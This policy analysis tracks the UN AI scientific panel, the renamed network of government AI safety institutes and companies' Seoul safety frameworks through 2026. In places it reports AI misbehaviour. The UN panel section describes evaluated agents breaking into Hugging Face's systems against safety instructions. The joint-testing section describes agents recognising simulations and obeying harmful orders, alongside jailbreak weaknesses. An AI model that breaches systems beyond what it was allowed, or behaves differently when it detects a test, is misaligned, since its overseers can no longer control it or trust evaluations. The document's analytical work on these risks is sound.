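| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact | Emerging risks at the frontier |
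| Safeguards | Useful methods exist, but even the best have serious limits | Many are improving but remain fallible; models can recognise tests; 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 |

### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all regions of the world and first met on 3 March 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

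The panel published its first assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report has seven parts:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in society, including health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security and the environment;
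- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children;
- management, governance and reliability.

Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes a problem raised in the summit report: governments need evidence to make good rules, but firm evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. Bengio went further in the panel's press release, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that ever more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Ressa warned that the interests behind the technology, "the forces driving AI forward", would not deliver its benefits.

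On paper, the two bodies divide the work sensibly, with the summit report covering frontier risks in depth and the UN panel covering a wider range of subjects that includes them. That division lasted less than three months after the preliminary report. On 21 September 2026, the panel released its first "thematic brief", which was about loss of control, a core subject of the summit report. The brief discusses an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

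Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The incident combined all three in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones.

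The International AI Safety Report introduced its Key Updates to provide this kind of quick response. In 2026 the response came from the UN panel, so the panel's work partly duplicates the report's, and the panel may be starting to take over its role.

The UN panel could take over the report without much difficulty. Britain has been looking for a permanent home for the report since at least January 2025, and the panel already has the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, as well as a worldwide mandate and a deadline. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. But Bengio and colleagues presented the panel as a complement to the report in February 2026, and neither side appears to have announced a merger. For now, the two compete mainly for Bengio's time and for the attention of officials, who may receive two long assessments of AI in the first half of 2027,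 both partly his work.

A merger would also have serious drawbacks. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels depend on a fragile balance. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and a panel that fails to balance the two loses its authority. The summit report leans towards scientific freedom, since one chair can overrule every government's nominee. The UN panel has the stronger claim to legitimacy, but more governments have a stake in what it writes. A move to the UN would probably not bring back the United States either, since it objects to the UN's role in AI even more than to the summits.

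### Criticism of the UN panel

Ahmed (2026) makes the most direct attack on the panel's independence in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. He alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which it has assessed, and reports that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. An acknowledged conflict is a good reason for full disclosure, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel's first brief was critical of OpenAI.

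Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the brief was still too kind. They object to the panel's "structural opacity", but mainly to how it assigns blame. In their view, the Hugging Face incident was an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight. They say OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were to be expected. They argue that by describing agents that "cheat" or make a "sacrifice", the panel presents a company's misconduct as a technical problem that needs research, when liability law would be enough. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar point about the preliminary report, arguing that its definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train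 the systems.

They are right that such language can let companies off lightly. But the panel did consider the ordinary explanation, neglect of basic cybersecurity, and called it the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. Its brief also discusses liability, including how hard it is to prove causation and to cover losses too large for one firm. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be at fault for a badly secured test and also have trained a model that knowingly breaks safety instructions. Fining the company would give it a reason to take more care, but nobody would learn from the fine how to train a better model.

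### Persistence and function

The International AI Safety Report clearly continued after the Paris summit. Britain had promised only one report, but two updates and another full edition followed. This alone gives little support to the channel claim, because every interpretation of the summits would lead us to expect the report to survive.

The test of function is more informative, and the report also passes it as a scientific assessment. It kept biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks while cutting much of the rest, which is evidence against the view that the summit products survived by becoming harmless. The report passes only in part as common ground between governments, because the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, no longer endorses it.

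## Did the network of safety institutes continue?

The network of government safety institutes still exists, with the same ten members, but it has a new name and a narrower job. It brings together some of the people who run the AI model tests that the International AI Safety Report summarises. Its two strongest institutes do their most important work outside the network, under voluntary agreements with companies.

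### Ten governments and no powers

Officials launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its members were, and still are, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four kinds of work that the members planned. They would research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the results. They would develop common ways of testing models, perhaps by testing some together, and agree on guidance, for example on how to interpret a test. They would also share information and tools with countries in every region and at every level of development.

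The members hedged each of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They described themselves as technical organisations and gave the network no power to demand a model from a company or delay its release. One member, the EU's AI Office, enforces rules on AI companies, but it gets that authority from European law.

### What the joint tests found

Network members tested models together three times between November 2024 and July 2025. In the pilot, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore wanted to find out what happens when several governments test the same model. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download, on school maths problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and a test of its abilities in 14 languages. These tests had little to do with severe risk, and the teams knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy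 for top models.

The governments' scores differed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's team measured 89.9 per cent on the maths problems and the American team measured 96.4. After comparing code, they traced the gap to how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much reasoning it allowed the model. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent once those settings matched. On the reading test, the Americans measured 82.7 per cent, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model for that test.

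Differences of this size would matter a lot for binding limits. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. If results varied as much as they did on the reading test, the same model would need the safeguards in Washington but not in London. Countries can't safely accept each other's results until they resolve these differences, so the pilot can be useful even though its subject is dull.

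The next exercise, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards worked slightly less well outside English, with results within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In five languages, including Mandarin and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning but still provided part of the harmful instructions.

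Britain led a second strand on hacking. Its team tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, running each task and prompt ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) draws only lessons about method, such as how much time members saved by using the same software. It also warns readers not to treat any result as a judgement on whether a model was unsafe or fit for release.

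The last and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain again led one on hacking. The United States did not take part.

In the strand on fraud and leaks, the better agent passed about 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. Because chatbots had done much better in the language tests, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that agents may be harder to keep safe. But the scores reflect competence as well as safety, since an agent could fail by carrying out a harmful order, refusing a harmless one or being unable to work its tools. In English, agents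 failed to execute about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

Members learned more about grading from the exercise. The two models used as judges disagreed with human graders on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and were too lenient in most languages. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed this as harmless. Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, and carried out harmful orders while cautioning against doing so in the real world.

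For the hacking strand, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two downloadable models, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), hardly improved its results. Faults in the test computers mattered more. The agents ran into them on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

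### Who ran the models

A few members did most of the technical work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each institute's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests or variations of their own. Canada and Kenya translated prompts, graded answers and wrote analyses, but there is no record of either running a model. Kenya also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent tests, which Singapore ran and scored with its own tools.

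Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not enable an institute to run one independently. They can't tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles, and Canada is not short of money. They also note that the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which are spoken in places that had little or no control over the grading. No Indian institute belongs to the network.

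These findings limit how far the channel claim applies, because it assumes that a government that decides to act will find a public body ready for the job. If Kenya's parliament wanted an outside test of every frontier model sold in the country, its institute would have a permanent team with some international experience but, as far as the public record shows, no computing power of its own.

### A new name, and then guidance

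Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025, but members kept meeting, usually alongside a large research conference. Their directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists representatives of every member except Kenya. At the meeting, Australia and Canada published a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content.

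CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, where members confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Two months later the members published what they had agreed on there. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and match the test conditions to the purpose. They should check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, make the main findings easy to understand, state their uncertainty, and account for different languages and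 cultures.

These are all hard to object to, and the five questions left open are more informative about the state of the field. Members and companies had not settled what evaluators should prioritise, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. Nor had they settled whether an evaluator should begin with a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm, although institutes set up to study severe risks would normally start with one.

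Members planned to continue these discussions at the Delhi summit in February 2026. In July they met in Seoul and discussed the difficulties of testing agents. They completed their first guidance document at the same time. They also published papers on some of the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision their test would inform. Canada argued for openness about methods, except for details that would help people build weapons or break safeguards.

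| Date | Place | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | Launch, mission statement and pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Paris | Tests in ten languages, with a strand on hacking |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Tests of AI agents; research agenda on AI-generated content |
| December 2025 | San Diego | New name; Britain becomes coordinator |
| February 2026 | Online, before a planned meeting in Delhi | Eight points of agreement and five open questions |
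| July 2026 | Seoul | First best-practice guidance; members' papers on open questions |

### The guidance, step by step

Members wrote the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test other people's models. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It takes evaluators through these steps:

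1. Before they begin, they write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. They explain why the chosen tasks measure that ability and not something else.
2. They survey existing tests. A test on which all the leading models score near the top no longer helps to compare them, and a model that saw the questions in training may score too well. Human scores on the same test help to show whether a result is good or bad.
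3. They decide whether software should do the grading at all. Automation tempts people to measure whatever a machine can grade easily, so they compare a sample of its grades with human ones.
4. They fix the procedure. The grading must be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Conditions should be close to real use, within the budget.
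5. They adjust prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities. They use two to five questions for first experiments and about 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, because tuning on the questions that count would distort it. They record every setting, including whether the model's safeguards were on.
6. They number each version of their code, start with small runs to catch mistakes early, and keep complete logs so that others can check the result.
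7. They look for faults. They read transcripts to see whether the model cheated, for example by searching for answers online, or recognised the test. They also check whether the provider served a weaker version of the model than usual, and they report how uncertain the scores are.

This is sound advice, and some of it addresses problems that members had run into, such as the mismatched settings in the pilot. Much of it builds on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI. The weakest part concerns models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The members advise evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and the members call measuring this an open line of research.

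The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by specialists, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. It also does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results. The omitted methods are the most relevant to severe risk. To learn whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, for example, evaluators need to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. To learn whether it might escape human control, they need to study how it behaves as an agent.

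Members made this choice because they expect new evaluators to start with automated tests and because many of the same practices apply to agents, the next subject on their list. Still, 20 months after the launch, they have agreed on how to run the simplest kind of test but not yet on how to run the kinds that matter most for the dangers governments named at Bletchley.

### What went with the word "safety"

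The network kept its research, testing and guidance in some form after it was renamed, but their purpose changed. In November 2024 members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. In December 2025 the UK government described their work as a science of measurement that would build public trust and so speed up the adoption of AI. Its announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name, never uses "risk", and does not mention joint tests or help for poorer countries.

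The clearest loss is guidance on how to interpret tests. The mission statement listed this as an example of what members would work on together, but the 2026 document excludes it. Members now advise on how to run tests but not on which results are too dangerous, and legislators need to know that if they want to limit dangerous models.

The new name only partly explains the change. Before Trump took office, the teams behind the pilot had already said that they were not trying to produce "safety-oriented results", and the joint tests stopped five months before the renaming. In most respects the new name described what members were already doing, though the testing of safeguards against fraud and crime in 2025 looks like an exception.

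Britain gave long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as reasons for the new focus. The news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). According to Rachovitsa, the network had rejected an earlier American and British proposal to rename it. If so, the two governments got their way within months, and "evolving priorities" do not fully explain the change.

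The American reasons were more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the points agreed in San Diego reflect many of CAISI's own efforts. So the United States stayed in a network that dropped the word "safety" and adopted much of the American testing method, but stopped backing a scientific report that kept severe risks at its centre. These two cases fit the view that American support for the summit products depended on what they gave up, though they don't prove it.

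### The British institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that AISI would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work, but it mattered more whether it would also drop accidental loss of control, which Rachovitsa's definition of "security" leaves out.

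Britain's AISI kept working on the risks that worried governments at Bletchley after it changed its name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers hacking, chemistry, biology and loss of control, including whether models could copy themselves to other computers.

AISI also supplies much of the network's software and methods. Members have used its free testing software, Inspect, since the pilot, and they used its statistical method to analyse the agent tests. The 2026 guidance refers readers to AISI's work on bringing out a model's abilities, grading long answers and hacking tasks, and to a paper on how to read test logs that AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million.

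### The American institute

CAISI's mission changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI also became the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. The new wording is friendlier to companies, but the institute continued to examine their models.

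OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such examinations in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested a model from each company before its release. The network as a whole has never publicly done this. Under Trump, CAISI renegotiated both agreements to match the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

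According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do and not just what it refuses. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

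When people who know about weapons test a model without its safeguards, they are making a serious attempt to find out whether it is dangerous. This is much closer to the institutes' original purpose than anything in the network's guidance. The agreements are also meant to help the government understand how America stands in the international competition over AI, an aim that was not in the network's mission statement.

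By the end of 2026 CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. The institute has also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

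Two former officials said the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the institute more attention and money. In February the United States had agreed with the network's other members that evaluators should be open about their methods and results. Six months later, because of CAISI's silence about its tests, outsiders could not judge whether it was following that advice, and legislators could not use its findings.

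### Access depends on consent

All of this testing depends on agreements that companies enter voluntarily. CAISI can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but its agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about it. A US executive order of June 2026 added a separate voluntary scheme for early access. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says it was unclear whether the scheme would connect with CAISI's tests or run alongside them.

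AISI is in the same position, because Britain has not passed an AI law that would entitle the institute to access a company's models. It does have more staff time and money to offer in return for access, such as expert testing that the company would otherwise have to pay for.

If a company refuses to let an institute test a model before release, the institute can test it afterwards as any customer would, with the safeguards on. Testing then is too late to affect the decision to release, and it shows less of what the model can do. If the company lets people download the model, the institute can study it more closely, which is probably one reason most of the network's joint tests used downloadable models. A government can put pressure on a company in other ways, including export controls, but neither institute has authority over those.

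Refusal may also be rarer than this suggests. The five American companies with agreements include most of the world's leading developers, and a company that turned down a test would have to explain why to customers and ministers. But the arrangement works only while companies see an advantage in it. They have the most reason to refuse when they expect a bad result or when a rival is about to release first, and the arrangement has not yet been tested in those situations.

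### A stronger result for the institutes than for the network

The network has kept all ten members through a change of government in Washington, and it still meets regularly. As a result, engineers from the ten governments know one another and increasingly test models in the same way, which would save time if their governments ever wanted to recognise each other's results.

Judged by what it does, the network has so far failed more than it has succeeded. It no longer publishes joint tests, and its guidance omits the kinds of test most directly relevant to biological weapons and loss of control. This fits the view that the summit products survived by giving up some of what they did, although the network never did much work on severe risks. Guidance on agents would improve this assessment if members also agreed on how to interpret their findings.

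AISI passes more clearly because it still studies the severe risks and publishes its findings. CAISI passes on the testing itself, but it has a small budget and no permanent head, and it does not publish its results. This makes it a much weaker basis for later limits than its list of agreements suggests.

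## Did the companies keep the commitments they made in Seoul?

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, which was the easiest of the Seoul commitments to keep. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Anthropic has dropped its version of that promise, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs. Yet OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another for safety reasons in 2026, so a company's written policy is a poor guide to what it will do.

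### What the companies promised

The companies agreed on three outcomes. They would manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, they would be accountable for doing so, and they would be suitably open about it to outsiders, including governments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online collection of AI policies. It has eight paragraphs on how to reach these outcomes, and the first five matter most:

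1. Companies assess a model's risks before they release it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
3. They explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including protection against theft of the model itself.
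4. They decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold, and they continue only if they judge that the remaining risk is below it. "In the extreme", they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. They keep investing in their ability to do all this.

In the other three paragraphs, companies commit to giving staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the plan, reporting publicly on its progress, and explaining how outsiders are involved. They may withhold sensitive details from the public but should still share them with their home governments.

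Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would be intolerable, and its tests then suggest that a new model can do this. The company adds filters that block such requests and tests whether people can get around them. It may release the model only if it judges that these or other safeguards are good enough. The company itself decides what is intolerable, runs the tests and judges the safeguards.

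The signatories also wrote that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, and that they would explain any changes publicly. Read literally, this covers the promise not to deploy a dangerous model, so a company that weakens that promise and publishes its reasons can claim that the text allows this. But the signatories did not make any of their promises depend on what their rivals do.

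They promised to set all this out in a safety framework before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. When the UK government announced the commitments, it added that companies would first take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate.

### Who signed and who published

Nine of the 16 companies that signed in May 2024 are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. Officials were still adding names to the UK government's list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three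 days before the Paris summit. In April 2025 Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, counted 20 signatories and called the future of such standards an open question because the summits had turned to other subjects.

METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, keeps an index of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The index listed 12 in late 2025. Six signatories had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

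A published framework can still lack what the companies promised to put in it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the 12 documents for nine elements. Three of these correspond closely to the Seoul text: capability levels that call for new safeguards, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. The last column of the table shows the A-to-F grades that outside reviewers gave some companies' frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

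| Company | Framework, late 2025 | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C- |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not rated |
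| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not rated |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not rated |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | D |
| Magic (joined later) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not rated |
| Naver | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not rated |
| Nvidia (joined later) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not rated |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No | Not rated |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | – | – | – | Not rated |
| Samsung | For on-device AI only | – | – | – | Not rated |
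| Mistral | None | – | – | – | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | – | – | – | D- |
| Inflection AI | None | – | – | – | Not rated |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – | – | Not rated |
| 01.AI (joined later) | None | – | – | – | Not rated |
| MiniMax (joined later) | None | – | – | – | Not rated |

Only six of the 20 signatories had a framework with all three elements. This is a strict test, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk or on the safeguards in place, so a company without capability thresholds has not necessarily broken its commitment. But the companies also promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and some of the thinner documents are about other harms. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code.

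Little had changed by December 2026, nearly two years after the deadline. In July the Future of Life Institute was still urging Zhipu and Mistral to publish a full framework, and there is no sign that the other four have produced one, so the count is probably still 12.

Some of the companies without a published framework have a partial excuse, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and not every signatory builds those. But every signatory promised to publish a framework, whatever it was building at the time. Zhipu relies on Chinese regulation, an approach the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

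Mistral objected to the institute's rating. The company told Axios that its customers can download its models and build in the controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). This is a reasonable argument for open models, but it does not excuse the missing framework. A company that lets people download its models cannot recall them afterward, so it has more reason than others to decide before release what would be too dangerous.

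### Grades at the deadline and in 2026

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories when the deadline passed. It assessed whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, how good its policies were as written and, where there was evidence, whether it followed them. It found that ten of the 16 had fallen short on at least one part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

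Meta and xAI were among the ten, although METR credits both with a framework. The results differ because METR counts documents, while the Midas Project asked whether each document contained everything the company had promised. The Midas Project also found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. However, several policies did cover the risks that experts had warned about most, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

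The newest ratings are those of the Future of Life Institute, which cover evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, one of which was the Seoul commitments. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Zhipu got a D-, and xAI and Mistral failed. (The other two companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed in Seoul.)

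The reviewers were strict and not neutral, and a different panel might have given a C+ where this one gave a D. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, was a founding research director at AISI. Another, Yi Zeng, is China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report.

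Their criticisms are more useful than the letter grades, because readers can check them against the companies' own texts. The reviewers said that frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Vague thresholds directly breach the Seoul text, under which people should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. METR had credited xAI with conditions for halting a release, so the company may have written down the conditions without saying who would act on them.

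The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in METR's comparison. The index did not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

The change is easiest to see in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company publishes every version with a list of differences. The first version dates from September 2023, and Anthropic has revised it eight times since. In November 2026, METR still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

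Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) set out groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed the third level of safeguards, which protects against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic would treat a model as above the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The company applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025.

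If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it would withdraw or delete the model, and it would pause training comparable models until its security was good enough. That comes close to the promise made in Seoul, which Anthropic said the policy helped to satisfy.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, three days after the Delhi summit ended. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved most of the demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic recommends these safeguards but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", wording that is still in version 3.4 (2026).

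| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without safeguards that keep risks acceptable | To keep existing safeguards, publish plans and explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks |
| When Anthropic must delay | When the required safeguards are not ready and interim measures fail | Only with "highly capable" models, and only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
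| If rivals lack safeguards | It may lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Stronger safeguards remain a recommendation to the industry |
| Seoul commitments | Named as something the policy helps to satisfy | Not mentioned |

The second row covers fewer cases than it appears to, because a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Below that level Anthropic has no duty to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. In Seoul companies promised to keep risk below a fixed limit, but Anthropic now asks whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and it may take into account how much danger other companies' models would pose anyway. If that comparison plays a major part in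 a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an outside trust must approve the risk assessment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the future safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

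All three rest on the argument that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company admits that this situation has not yet happened.

Williams and Freund examined the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation whose members may hold different views on it. They accept that the competition problem is real and add another argument for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

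They also point out that the old promise was always conditional, since a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked them. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if others did not follow, but it now starts with weaker ones and adds to them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

Their objections are still serious. Dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because such a release would no longer break its word. An actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to solve the problem Anthropic describes. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return. If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. The new measures also rely mostly on the company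 reporting on itself.

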